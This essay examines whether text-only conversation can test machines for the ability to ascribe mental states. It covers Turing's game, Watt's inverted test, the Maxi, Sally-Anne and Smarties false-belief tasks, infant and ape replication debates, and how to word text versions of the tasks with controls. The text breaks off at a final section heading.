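# Text-only conversation as a test of mental states in machines

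## The typed test, the false-belief task and the two questions they raise

In a conversational test, the only evidence about a machine is the text it exchanges with others. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the human from the machine. Psychologists have a much narrower test for children, the false-belief task. In a common version, a child watches one doll hide a marble and a second doll move it while the first is away, and then has to say where the first doll will look. The right answer depends on where the first doll wrongly believes the marble is, not on where the child knows it is.

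In 1996 Stuart Watt discussed the two tests together in a *Psycoloquy* article, *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*. He asked what part the everyday understanding of other minds plays in Turing's test, and whether a typed conversation could test a machine for that understanding. His difficulty came from what each test lets its participants see.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game, arguing that settling what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think" would come down to an opinion poll. In the first version, a man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, sits in another. The interrogator asks them questions and then has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help.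 Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman gains her nothing, since the man can type the same words. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

The players answer in writing, and preferably in type, so that the interrogator gets no clues from their voices. Turing's ideal was a teleprinter, a typewriter wired to another in the next room, though he allowed a go-between to carry the questions and answers. The interrogator cannot see or touch the players either. Turing counted this as a merit because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Artificial skin would not make a machine any better at thinking, and he saw no reason to penalize a machine for its appearance. Players may also boast of strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot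 ask for a demonstration.

The test can still cover whatever people can put into words, which Turing thought included almost every field of human endeavour. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't mention the error, but it may be deliberate, since making human mistakes would help a machine pass as a person. None of the sample questions is about what another person believes.

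Turing conceded that the game puts machines at a disadvantage, because one might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He called this objection very strong, but said it would not matter if a machine could play well anyway. A good performance therefore counts in the machine's favour, but a poor one may show only that it imitates people badly. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

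Later writers simplified the roles. In the usual version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an interrogator must tell a person from a machine. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), puts the machine, the person and a human judge in three separate rooms linked by teletype. The five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of Turing's forecast, as the encyclopedia points out, and anyone running the test can change them.

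People now also use "Turing test" for behavioural tests of mind in general, and some find the idea already in Descartes. Others use the name for a much stronger thesis, that certain behaviour logically guarantees a mind. According to the encyclopedia, Turing made the more modest claim that if something can hold a conversation with us, we have good grounds for thinking it has intelligence like ours, and this implies nothing about things that cannot. But once people treat the game as a test of mind in general, it is fair to ask how well it tests particular parts of a mind, and the understanding of other people is an obvious one to try.

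### Ascribing beliefs and having them

To ascribe a mental state is to treat someone or something as having it. An interrogator might type that Ruth left her umbrella in the hall, that her brother moved it to the car while she slept, and that she is now awake and wants to go out. The interrogator then asks where Ruth will go for the umbrella. If the machine types "to the hall", its answer fits Ruth's belief, which is some evidence that it can ascribe beliefs to people.

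Now suppose the machine adds, "I think it is going to rain." This raises the question of whether the machine has a belief of its own, which its correct answer about Ruth does not help settle.

The two abilities can come apart. Three-year-old children have beliefs of their own about where the chocolate is, and yet, as the experiments below show, they commonly fail to predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. For the opposite case, imagine a simple program that keeps a list of who was in the room each time an object moved. It could answer correctly about Ruth every time, and few people would conclude that the program believes anything. (Some would deny that it ascribes anything either, and say that it only produces the answers an ascriber would.)

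The judge in Turing's game also ascribes mental states, since deciding that a hidden partner has a mind is itself an ascription. In this game, it is especially easy to confuse the question of how people decide whether something has a mind with the question of whether it actually has one. Watt (1998) acknowledged in *Seeing things as people*, the thesis that contains another version of his article, that studying the judge can answer the first question but leaves the second aside.

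### Naive psychology

Naive psychology is the everyday ability to understand and predict others by ascribing mental states to them. For example, a neighbour uses it to conclude that a woman patting one pocket after another on her doorstep thinks she has lost her keys. *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* describes it as a natural faculty that evolved for life in complex societies. Watt's earlier report, *The Naive Psychology Manifesto*, describes it as our ability to see one another "as minds rather than as bodies".

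The same ability goes by several names. Philosophers tend to call it folk psychology, and psychologists tend to call it theory of mind. Watt had switched to "common-sense psychology" by the time of his thesis. He avoided "naive psychology" because artificial intelligence researchers had tied it to one method, writing common sense down as sentences of logic, and "theory of mind" because the word "theory" suggests to some readers a body of laws like Newton's.

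Watt found that the judge in a Turing test uses naive psychology to interpret the replies, which led him to propose an inverted Turing test, in which the machine does the judging. The machine also needs naive psychology, or at least the appearance of it, because a system that could not recognise and respond to people's mental states would be easy to tell from a human being. So one might hope to use the Turing test to look for this one ability. The simplest tests of it that Watt could point to were two experiments involving a mistaken belief, which psychologists had devised for children in the 1980s.

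### Why the belief has to be false

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff published "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" Primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but the article led psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others also replied to the article, discussing what would count as evidence.

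They argued that predicting what someone will do is not enough. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate this with an observer who knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another person searching for food. The observer may expect the person to look in the basket. That prediction could rest on the thought that she believes the chocolate is there, but it could just as well rest on the fact that the chocolate is there. When a belief is true, the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction cannot show which of them the observer used.

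When a person's belief is false, predicting what they will do from that belief gives a different answer from predicting it from the state of the world. Suppose someone moves chocolate from a basket to a cupboard while the other person is away. Asked where that person will look for it, an observer who goes by the state of the world will say "the cupboard", and one who goes by the person's belief will say "the basket".

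This rules out one shortcut but not another. An observer could also answer "the basket" without considering belief, by following the rule that people look for an object where it was at the start. To detect this, an experimenter needs a true-belief control, which is a matched story in which the person watches the move and so knows about it. The table compares the cases.

| Story | Where the chocolate is now | Where it was at the start | Where the person believes it is |
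|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves the chocolate | basket | basket | basket |
| Someone moves it while the person is away | cupboard | basket | basket |
| Someone moves it while the person watches | cupboard | basket | cupboard |

An observer who always answers with the object's current location will get the second story wrong, and one who always answers with its starting place will get the third wrong. Only an observer who in some way keeps track of what the person saw will answer all three correctly. The 1978 argument is the case for using the second story, which psychologists turned into an experiment.

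### Maxi and the chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, at the University of Salzburg, published the first of these experiments in 1983. They tested children between three and nine years old. PsyBlog, a psychology website, describes the props as dolls and matchboxes, with the matchboxes standing for kitchen cupboards. Retellings differ over small points, such as whether the boy or his mother first puts the chocolate away, but the sequence is always the same:

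1. The chocolate goes into the blue cupboard, and a boy named Maxi knows that it is there.
2. Maxi goes out to play.
3. While he is away and cannot see, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard.
4. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate.
5. The experimenter asks, "Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?"

The child answers by pointing. The blue cupboard is right, since nothing has happened to change Maxi's mind about it.

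Each child saw two such sketches and passed by pointing to the right place in both. According to Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57 per cent of those between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

A wrong answer might mean only that the child had lost track of the story, so Wimmer and Perner checked whether children remembered where the object had been at first. In the middle age group, only about 20 per cent of the errors went with a failure to remember. Most of the children who answered wrongly remembered where the chocolate had started out, but pointed to where it really was when asked where Maxi would look.

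Later in the sketches, the character wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth, and the child had to say where he would send each of them. Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, so he will try to mislead a rival by naming the green one, where the rival will find the chocolate. He will try to help a friend by naming the blue one, where the friend will find nothing. A child who answered according to where the chocolate really was would get both wrong. Among the children who had correctly said where the character would search, 85 per cent of the replies about the rival and the friend were also correct, regardless of the children's age. This makes their first answer harder to attribute to luck or to a rule of naming the place where the object started, because the later answers require combining the same false belief with a new intention.

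Wimmer and Perner tested another group of children with what they called a more story-like situation, in which two characters had conflicting goals. One character made a convenient remark, and the child had to judge whether it was a lie. Children aged four to five recognised the lie 28 per cent of the time, and those aged five to six 94 per cent of the time. Wimmer and Perner concluded that the ability to represent the relationship between one person's knowledge or beliefs and another's emerges and becomes established at around four to six years.

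The youngest children's failures are less conclusive. Later researchers recorded where young children look instead of asking them a question, and found signs that some who give the wrong answer aloud are sensitive to false beliefs. An incorrect answer may reflect some difficulty with the spoken question itself, though a correct one is fairly good evidence that the child is ascribing a belief.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

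Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the procedure to find out whether autistic children have particular trouble imputing beliefs to others. Their version is shorter and has become the standard illustration of the task. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and asks the child which is which. This naming question makes sure that the child can follow the rest. Sally then puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and hides it in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

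The experimenter then asks two more control questions: where the marble really is, and where it was in the beginning. A child who answers both correctly but says "in the box" to the belief question has followed the events without taking into account that Sally doesn't know the marble was moved.

Sixty-one children took part: 20 autistic children, 14 with Down's syndrome and 27 with neither diagnosis. All of them passed the control questions. Twenty-three of the 27 children with neither diagnosis (85 per cent) and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86 per cent) answered the belief question correctly, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20 per cent) did.

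The autistic group had the highest mental age of the three, so general ability does not explain the gap, and the control questions make poor memory an unlikely cause. Baron-Cohen and colleagues took the result as support for a specific deficit in ascribing beliefs. Psychologists have since become more doubtful that such a deficit explains autism, partly because some autistic children pass in every study. The test's design has held up well, though. A wrong answer to the belief question is informative because the other answers show what the child did understand.

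Leslie and Frith repeated the experiment in 1988 with human actors in place of the dolls and found similar results. This suggests that children attribute beliefs to dolls much as they do to people, at least when they can see the doll or person.

### The Smarties tube

The third classic task, which Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987, involves no transfer. It is called the unexpected-contents task or, after the sweets, the Smarties task. The experimenter shows a child a closed Smarties tube and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, closes it again, and asks what the child thought was in it before it was opened. Most three-year-olds say pencils. They cannot report the false belief they held moments earlier.

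The same props can also test what a child thinks someone else believes. *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks* describes a variant in which a friend of the child waits in another room and never sees the pencils. The child is then asked what the friend will think is in the box. *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, a 2020 study of 120 Polish children, used two experimenters and a chocolate box containing coloured pencils. In this version the absent person is a real adult whom the child has just met, one of the experimenters, who sat down at the table with the child and then left the room, promising to come back.

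A question about another person's false belief can be harder than one about your own. *False belief understanding and “cool” inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children* (2015) reports results for 98 children. It found that 42 per cent of the three-year-olds and 68 per cent of the four-year-olds correctly recalled their own earlier belief. Only 19 and 38 per cent answered correctly about someone else's belief, although every child had passed the control question. A machine's answers about its own earlier mistake and about someone else's would also need separate scores.

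### What the children saw and what they heard

People often retell these experiments as stories, which makes them look more verbal than they were. The next table separates what the experimenters showed the children from what they said to them.

| Task | Shown | Spoken | The child's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi | the dolls, the matchbox cupboards, the move in Maxi's absence | who the characters are, what they are doing and want; the question | pointing to a cupboard |
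| Sally and Anne | two dolls, basket, box and marble; Sally leaving and returning; Anne moving the marble | the dolls' names, Sally's walk; the belief and control questions | indicating a place |
| Smarties | the closed tube, then the pencils; in some versions, a person leaving the room | questions about what is inside, what the child thought, or what the other person will think | a word such as "Smarties" |

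In the Sally and Anne task, the child needs speech to learn the dolls' names and what the experimenter wants to find out, and without it could hardly tell that a doll lying to one side of the table had gone for a walk. But the child can see the central fact, that Sally was not there when the marble moved. No one tells the child what Sally believes, so the child has to work it out from who was present at which moment, with the basket and the box still in view.

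Watt therefore judged that neither Wimmer and Perner's test nor Baron-Cohen and colleagues' test was "principally linguistic", and that either would need some translation to fit Turing's game. He observed that a typed conversation can represent the puppets only by referring in words to people nobody can see. He thought that questions about such people shift subtly from psychological to hypothetical, and he left open whether the shift would change the results.

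## Whether text carries enough evidence of the ability to ascribe mental states

Watt's difficulty with the puppets would matter less if another typed test could do the same job, so in his thesis he asked more generally whether naive psychology can be evaluated purely through language. He had reason to doubt it, because animals without language seem to understand one another's minds to some extent. The ability therefore does not depend on words, and a test that uses only words might miss part of it.

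He answered yes, "given enough time", and offered the novels of Jane Austen as his evidence.

### The argument from Jane Austen

When we read Austen, Watt wrote, we are fully aware of the mental states she ascribes to her characters, although everything reaches us on paper. In time we also learn how gifted she was at understanding people. He said little more about it, but the argument seems to go like this:

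1. A reader of Austen has only text to go on.
2. From the text, the reader can tell that Austen was very good at ascribing mental states.
3. So text alone can carry enough evidence to show that its writer has this ability.
4. A typed conversation gives a judge the same kind of evidence as a novel, and lets the judge ask questions as well.
5. So a typed conversation can show that a participant has the ability, if it lasts long enough.

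Text can show that its writer is able to ascribe mental states. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma Woodhouse believes that the vicar, Mr Elton, is courting her friend Harriet, and she convinces Harriet of it. Mr Elton is really courting Emma, and thinks she has been encouraging him. The reader sees most of this through Emma's eyes, but Mr Elton's remarks contain enough clues for an attentive reader to spot the mistake before Emma does. To write those chapters, Austen had to keep three people's beliefs separate from one another and from the facts, and also judge what a reader would guess.

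Step 1 is less secure than it looks, because readers of Austen have more than the text. They know that she was a person who made the story up herself, and they would expect any adult to have some understanding of other people. The novel only has to show them how much she had. A clerk who copied out *Emma* would produce the same words, but they would not be evidence of his own understanding of people. The judge cannot assume any of this about a machine, and may be trying to find out whether its words are more like Austen's or the clerk's. Watt himself made a similar point in reply to the view that only the letters matter when we judge a pen pal. He said that knowing the pen pal is human does affect our judgement.

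Austen also chose the characters and misunderstandings in *Emma*, and could leave out any that she found hard. She could not be wrong about what Mr Elton believed, because she invented his beliefs, and readers can judge only whether they are plausible. In Wimmer and Perner's experiment, by contrast, the experimenters chose the case, and the events of the story determined where Maxi would look. Austen could revise a chapter until it held together, and no reader could ask her what Mr Elton would have done if Harriet had been rich.

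A conversation solves much of this because the questioner can pick the cases, change a detail and ask again, so step 4 is the strongest part of the argument. But a conversation is usually much shorter than a novel. *Emma* has roughly 160,000 words, while two people who take turns typing at forty words a minute exchange about two hundred in Turing's five minutes. Watt did not say how much time would be enough. The amount of text may matter less than who chooses the questions, though. A child can answer the Sally and Anne question with one word or by pointing, and the answer is informative because the experimenters arranged the alternatives beforehand.

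Even with these repairs, the argument shows only that text can reveal the ability in someone who writes well. It gives no reason to think that people who write badly understand others badly. A market trader may know at a glance which customer will pay more but be unable to write a page of dialogue.

### Dennett and the unrestricted question

People who can talk about anything soon refer to mental states without trying to. In Turing's 1950 paper, an imaginary interrogator questions a witness about a sonnet. The witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator suggests that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas, and the witness replies, "I don't think you're serious." In these three remarks, they ascribe a wish to people in general, an attitude to a character in Dickens and a state of mind to the interrogator.

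Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, a 1985 essay with a later postscript, complained that people underestimate the scale of such a test "by orders of magnitude". One of his examples, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence". Readers take "they" to mean the group, but if the verb is "feared", they take it to mean the committee. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be drawing on some idea of what committees worry about and what marchers might want.

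Dennett defended short tests by comparing them to a test for great cities. A city passes if a visitor, on a day chosen at random, can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers them all almost certainly offers much more. Likewise, a few well-chosen questions can support a conclusion about many abilities that nobody tested. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a note to an artificial intelligence newsgroup, summarized Dennett's view that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" but that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

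Dennett's comparison with a test for great cities holds only if nobody builds a city to pass the test. A town council that knew the list in advance could hire an orchestra and borrow a Rembrandt without making the town a great city. Something similar can happen with questions. Language models now usually get sentences like Winograd's right, but this doesn't show what other abilities they have. Dennett's argument therefore supports free questioning better than it supports any fixed set of questions, and the false-belief tasks are almost entirely fixed.

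### French and the taste of Coca-Cola

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, thought that typed questions reveal even the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. He called such questions "subcognitive". For example, the interrogator might ask the players to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find it good for the bear and dreadful for the star, though they may struggle to explain why. The interrogator polls people from the same culture beforehand, puts the same questions to both hidden players, and picks as the human whichever player's answers are closer to the poll results.

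Ten years later French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, extended the method to questions about bodily experience. One asks which of these feels most like holding a mouthful of Coca-Cola: having cold water poured over your head, having someone slap your backside, having your foot wake up after being asleep, or holding a mouthful of cold soup. Everyone he asked chose the foot without hesitation, although nobody had asked them this before. French doubted that a computer with no mouth and no feet could answer such questions consistently. He concluded that Turing's screen did not need to be removed, since the interrogator can already find out about the body behind it.

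This is a powerful way of telling two players apart, but it reveals much less about any one ability. If a machine rates "Flugly" oddly, the interrogator learns that its associations differ from those of the people in the poll. The machine might still understand that Ruth will go to the hall for her umbrella. French made the same point about intelligence. He imagined islanders who know no flying animal except the seagull, and who certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats would fail, because the islanders are testing for the ability to fly like a seagull. French argued that Turing's test similarly tests for being intelligent like a human being from a particular culture. He accepted that a person with eyes on his knees would also fail Turing's test, and that failing it proves nothing.

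An interrogator could adapt the method to naive psychology. She might ask the machine to rate, from one to ten, how embarrassed a host would be if a guest gave her the same vase she had given that guest last year, and then compare its rating with people's ratings in a poll. A close match over many such questions would suggest that the machine ascribes feelings much as people do. A machine that does so might still match poorly if it had learned different manners from the people polled.

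French was pessimistic about machines because he assumed that a computer would need either a human life or programmers to type in every association, an idea he thought absurd. A language model has another source, the writing of people who have drunk Coca-Cola and felt their feet wake up. French also printed the answer to his question, so a model trained on his article could repeat it. New questions would avoid that problem, but experiments are still needed to show whether written language carries the associations well enough for a model's answers to match a poll.

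### Harnad's pen pal and his robot

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted to test machines on more than text conversation. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he sorted Turing tests into levels by how much of what people can do a machine must match. Levels T2 and T3 are the relevant ones here.

T2 is the usual typed test, in which the machine receives and produces only text. Harnad called it the pen-pal version. To pass, a machine must be able to correspond as a real pen pal could, with any number of people and for a lifetime if need be. This fits Watt's "given enough time" rather well, since the judge can take as long as they want.

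T3 is the robotic version, in which the machine must also deal with objects, people and events as we do, without anyone being able to tell its behaviour from a person's over a lifetime. T3 includes T2, because writing letters is one of the things people do.

Harnad thought T2 alone was too little for two reasons. People can do much more than exchange words, so a test of words samples only part of their capacity. He also found it hard to see how words could have their meanings unless people could already pick out and handle the things the words are about. To show the gap, he imagined slipping a blue object into an envelope and asking the pen pal to comment on it. A computer with no way of seeing or touching would have nothing to say. (The philosopher Donald Davidson had a related worry, that typed words do not show whether a machine means anything by them.)

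Harnad agreed with French that exchanging letters draws on bodily abilities, even when nobody encloses an object, and cited him in support. Unlike Harnad, French held that if the typed test already depends on having a human body, adding a robot makes an excessively hard test harder for no purpose. He also thought that symbols alone are probably a hopeless way to build a mind but can still be enough to test one.

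T3 would add to the evidence of the ability to ascribe mental states, because people often show that they understand others without saying anything. A father lowers his voice when his daughter comes into the room, and a passer-by holds up a dropped glove where its owner will see it. A pen pal can only describe such acts. T3 would also remove Watt's problem with the puppets, since a robot could watch Sally leave the room. However, the robot would also have to do many things unrelated to other minds, such as walking about and picking up marbles, and failing T3 because it kept dropping the marble would not be evidence about its naive psychology.

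Harnad's general point that words are only part of what people can do does not settle whether a typed test misses much evidence of the ability to ascribe mental states. It may miss little if people exercise this ability mostly in language, but psychologists have looked for it in infants and apes, who cannot talk.

### Evidence from infants and apes

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that watching a scene demands very little of a child, so experimenters record where infants look and what they do.

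Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. Two-year-olds watched films of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up, and the woman reached through to get the ball. In the test films, she turned away and the puppet took the ball out of the scene, so its real location could not attract the children's attention. The windows then lit up again, and an eye tracker recorded where the children looked before the woman moved. They tended to look at the window above the box where she had reason to think the ball was.

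Other experimenters used actions or preferences. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) describe studies in which infants responded to an adult dealing with a box. The infants apparently thought she wanted the toy inside it, or just wanted an empty box open, depending on what she had seen earlier. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 118 children aged 15 months. They watched two onlookers each open a box for a third character, who wanted a particular toy. Someone had switched the contents of the boxes beforehand, sometimes while the onlookers watched and sometimes while they were away. An onlooker who opened the wrong box might therefore have been trying to help, and the toddlers took this into account when preferring one onlooker to the other. There was already enough such work for Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) to include false beliefs in a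 review of the mental states that infants can reason about.

For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man went looking for an object, or for a person in an ape costume, that had moved while he was away. They reported that the apes tended to look where he wrongly expected to find it.

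If these results hold, some creatures can take account of false beliefs and yet would score nothing on a typed test. But several of the infant results have not held up well:

- Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the 2007 result in 48 two- to three-year-olds. They failed again with 78 children aged 25 months, in a study whose plan they had registered in advance.
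- Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of non-verbal measure. Neither the measure based on anticipatory looking nor the one based on interaction reproduced earlier findings. They note that results from spoken false-belief tasks, by contrast, replicate very well.
- Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, had Southgate and Csibra themselves on the team. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could with 160 children and found no evidence that the children were anticipating the woman's actions at all.
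- *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* reports two more preregistered studies, which used increasingly realistic material. The earlier results still did not appear, and simpler explanations could account for most of the looking.

In the study by Kampis and colleagues, only about half of the children looked to the right place even when the woman had no false belief and was about to make an ordinary reach. If a child does not anticipate an ordinary reach, her failure to anticipate a mistaken one does not show that she has no grasp of beliefs. The method has therefore failed to demonstrate the ability in two-year-olds, but it has not shown that they lack it.

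A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, tried to settle an easier question, whether people look differently at a character who knows where something is than at one who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues set out the method in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* before collecting any data, and published the results under the same title in 2025. The group included Renée Baillargeon as well as people who had reported failed replications, so it would be hard to blame the outcome on one side's methods. The 703 adults clearly looked differently depending on whether the character knew, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although toddlers in the pilot studies had correctly anticipated where a character with a simple goal was heading.

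The project did not test false beliefs, but its results are relevant to them. Powell and colleagues warn that a child could pass some of the non-verbal tasks by tracking only whether someone knows or is ignorant, and the toddlers in ManyBabies 2 showed no sign of doing even that. It would therefore be rash to base a case against typed tests on infants' understanding of false beliefs. The adults are better evidence for that case, because they took account of what a character knew without being asked to say so, and a typed transcript does not record such behaviour.

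Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) suggest how the early and later findings might fit together. On their account, infants and toddlers first respond practically to a misinformed person they are interacting with. Only at preschool age can children judge what a third person believes, or work out what that person would do in a past, future or hypothetical situation. Answering a typed question about Maxi requires the later ability. If Moll and colleagues are right, someone could have the earlier understanding and still answer wrongly.

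The two are probably related, however. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* reports that 45 infants' attention to other people's intentional actions at 10 to 12 months predicted their performance on false-belief tasks at age four. In an earlier study of 15 infants, attention to musical tones did not predict later false-belief performance. The samples are small, but several laboratories have found a similar link.

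### What language contributes

In spoken tasks, by contrast, language and the understanding of false beliefs are closely connected. Karen Milligan, Janet Wilde Astington and Lisa Ain Dack (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven and found that children with better language did better on false-belief tasks. The relation was moderate to large, even after they allowed for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief performance more strongly than early false-belief performance predicted later language, as one would expect if language helps children to understand beliefs.

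Children with poor language may fail tests of ascribing mental states because they misunderstand the question, not because they lack the ability. Deaf children help to separate these explanations, because those with hearing parents often have late or limited access to language. Brenda Schick, Peter de Villiers and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind: A Study of Deaf Children*, tested 176 deaf children between about four and eight. Those with hearing parents did worse than hearing children of the same age, but those with deaf parents did just as well, so deafness itself was not the problem. Vocabulary and a grasp of sentences such as "she thought that the ball was in the box" predicted success even on tasks that used very little language, where misunderstanding the question is a less likely cause of failure.

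Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language and used few signs for mental states. These adults did badly on a false-belief task that needed little language. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also improved on the task.

Language therefore seems to help people acquire the ability to ascribe mental states, as well as report on it. If much of what we know about false beliefs comes to us through language, then a typed test is closer to that ability than Harnad's pen-pal argument implies. But people who needed language to acquire the ability may not need it every time they use it, as the adults' glances in ManyBabies 2 suggest.

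### The errors to expect

A typed test is likely to miss an ability that a machine does not express in words. For example, a hospital delivery robot might slow down when the nurse ahead has not seen it and keep its speed when she has. It may be keeping track of what people know or following a crude rule about faces. Trials in the corridor could help decide between these explanations, for example by having the nurse see the robot in a mirror. A conversational test could not, because the robot does not produce text. Watt's "given enough time" helps a machine that needs more chances to show its ability in words, but it does not help this robot.

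It is also easy to make the opposite mistake of crediting a machine with the whole ability because it can manage the verbal part. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined 41 open-weight language models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) to explore which parts of human cognition can emerge in a learner trained only on the statistics of language. Suppose one of these models answers every question about Maxi and Sally correctly. If a five-year-old did that, we would expect her to be able to keep a birthday present secret and to warn a friend who was about to sit on a wet bench. That expectation is reasonable because these abilities tend to develop together in children. All 8,891 participants in Milligan and colleagues' meta-analysis were children. We cannot assume that the same abilities go together in a language model,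 and asking it another hundred typed questions would not show that they do.

A text-only test may be enough to judge how well a program will understand people in typed conversation, since a program that only types arguably needs no naive psychology beyond what such conversation requires. But the test is not much help in deciding whether to let the same program drive a delivery robot.

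## How a false-belief scenario is turned into text

To give the Sally and Anne task to a machine in a typed conversation, a tester has to describe the dolls, the containers and the marble in words. The events are easy to describe, but it is hard to do so without hinting that Sally's absence matters. A child can see for herself that Sally is missing when the marble moves, whereas a reader has to be told, and people usually mention things because they matter.

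### Sally and Anne in six messages

The table sets out the scene as a tester might type it.

| Message | What the child saw | What the reader gets from the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally has a basket and Anne has a box." | Two dolls, each with a container | The names of the only two likely answers |
| "Sally puts her marble in the basket." | The doll putting the marble away | Sally, the marble and the basket together in one sentence |
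| "Sally leaves the room." | The doll going off to one side | A hint that her leaving will matter |
| "While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box." | Anne moving the marble, with Sally out of sight | The fact that the move and the absence coincide, which the child had to notice |
| "Sally comes back." | The doll returning | A hint that the question will be about her |
| "Where will Sally look for her marble?" | Both containers, while hearing the same question | Nothing new, though the containers are now only words in earlier messages |

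The fourth message matters most, because the tester can make the task easier or harder by rewording it. Here are five versions, from the least help to the most:

- "Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box." The reader has to remember that Sally has left, and work out the rest.
- "While Sally is away, Anne moves the marble." The reader no longer has to connect the move with her absence.
- "Anne moves the marble. Sally does not see this." The reader no longer has to work out what Sally's absence kept her from seeing.
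- "Anne moves the marble. Sally does not know." The reader only has to get from her ignorance to the place where she last saw the marble.
- "Anne moves the marble. Sally still thinks it is in the basket." The reader can copy the answer.

A child watching the dolls can see that Sally didn't stop in the doorway and that Anne didn't call out to her, but someone reading the story might reasonably wonder about both. If the text leaves out too many of these details, sensible readers will give wrong answers, so the tester has to include enough of them without making the inference for the reader.

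The control questions also test something different in text. A child who says where the marble was at the beginning has remembered it, but a machine still has the second message in its input. The question can show that the machine followed the story, but it hardly tests memory.

### What the other versions rule out

The tester also needs a true-belief control, in which Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box, then leaves the room and comes back. Sally leaves and returns in both stories so that the words describing this can't be used to tell them apart. With this control, the tester can detect a machine that answers as if the character in such a story must be mistaken.

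Another version swaps the two containers in the story. Sally puts the marble in the box, and Anne moves it to the basket while Sally is away, so the correct answer is now "the box". This version catches a machine that has simply learned to say "basket". A machine is fairly likely to have learned this, since psychology textbooks and websites have retold the original for decades. The tester can also swap the containers in the true-belief control, which gives four stories in all.

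| Rule for answering | Original: basket | Sally watches: box | Swapped: box | Swapped, Sally watches: basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the marble is now | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Say where the marble was at first | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Always say "basket" | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| If the story contains "while Sally is away", say where it was at first; if not, say where it is now | right | right | right | right |

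The last rule gives the right answer for all four stories without tracking what Sally knows. The tester could expose this by having Anne telephone Sally and tell her about the move, so that Sally is away but knows where the marble is. Someone could patch the rule to handle telephone calls, then letters and open windows, but each patch would bring it closer to a record of what Sally has found out.

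In an unexpected-contents version, nothing is moved, so a machine cannot answer by naming an object's starting place. "This closed Smarties tube has pencils in it and no Smarties. Ben has never seen it before, and he does not open it. What does Ben think is inside?" But a machine can succeed by repeating the label, so this story needs its own control, in which Ben looks inside first. The story also gives the reader more help than the Maxi or Sally stories do. The child in the original experiment recognised a Smarties tube and guessed its contents wrongly, while the reader learns the true contents at the start and is then told that Ben does not look inside.

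### Kosinski's forty tasks

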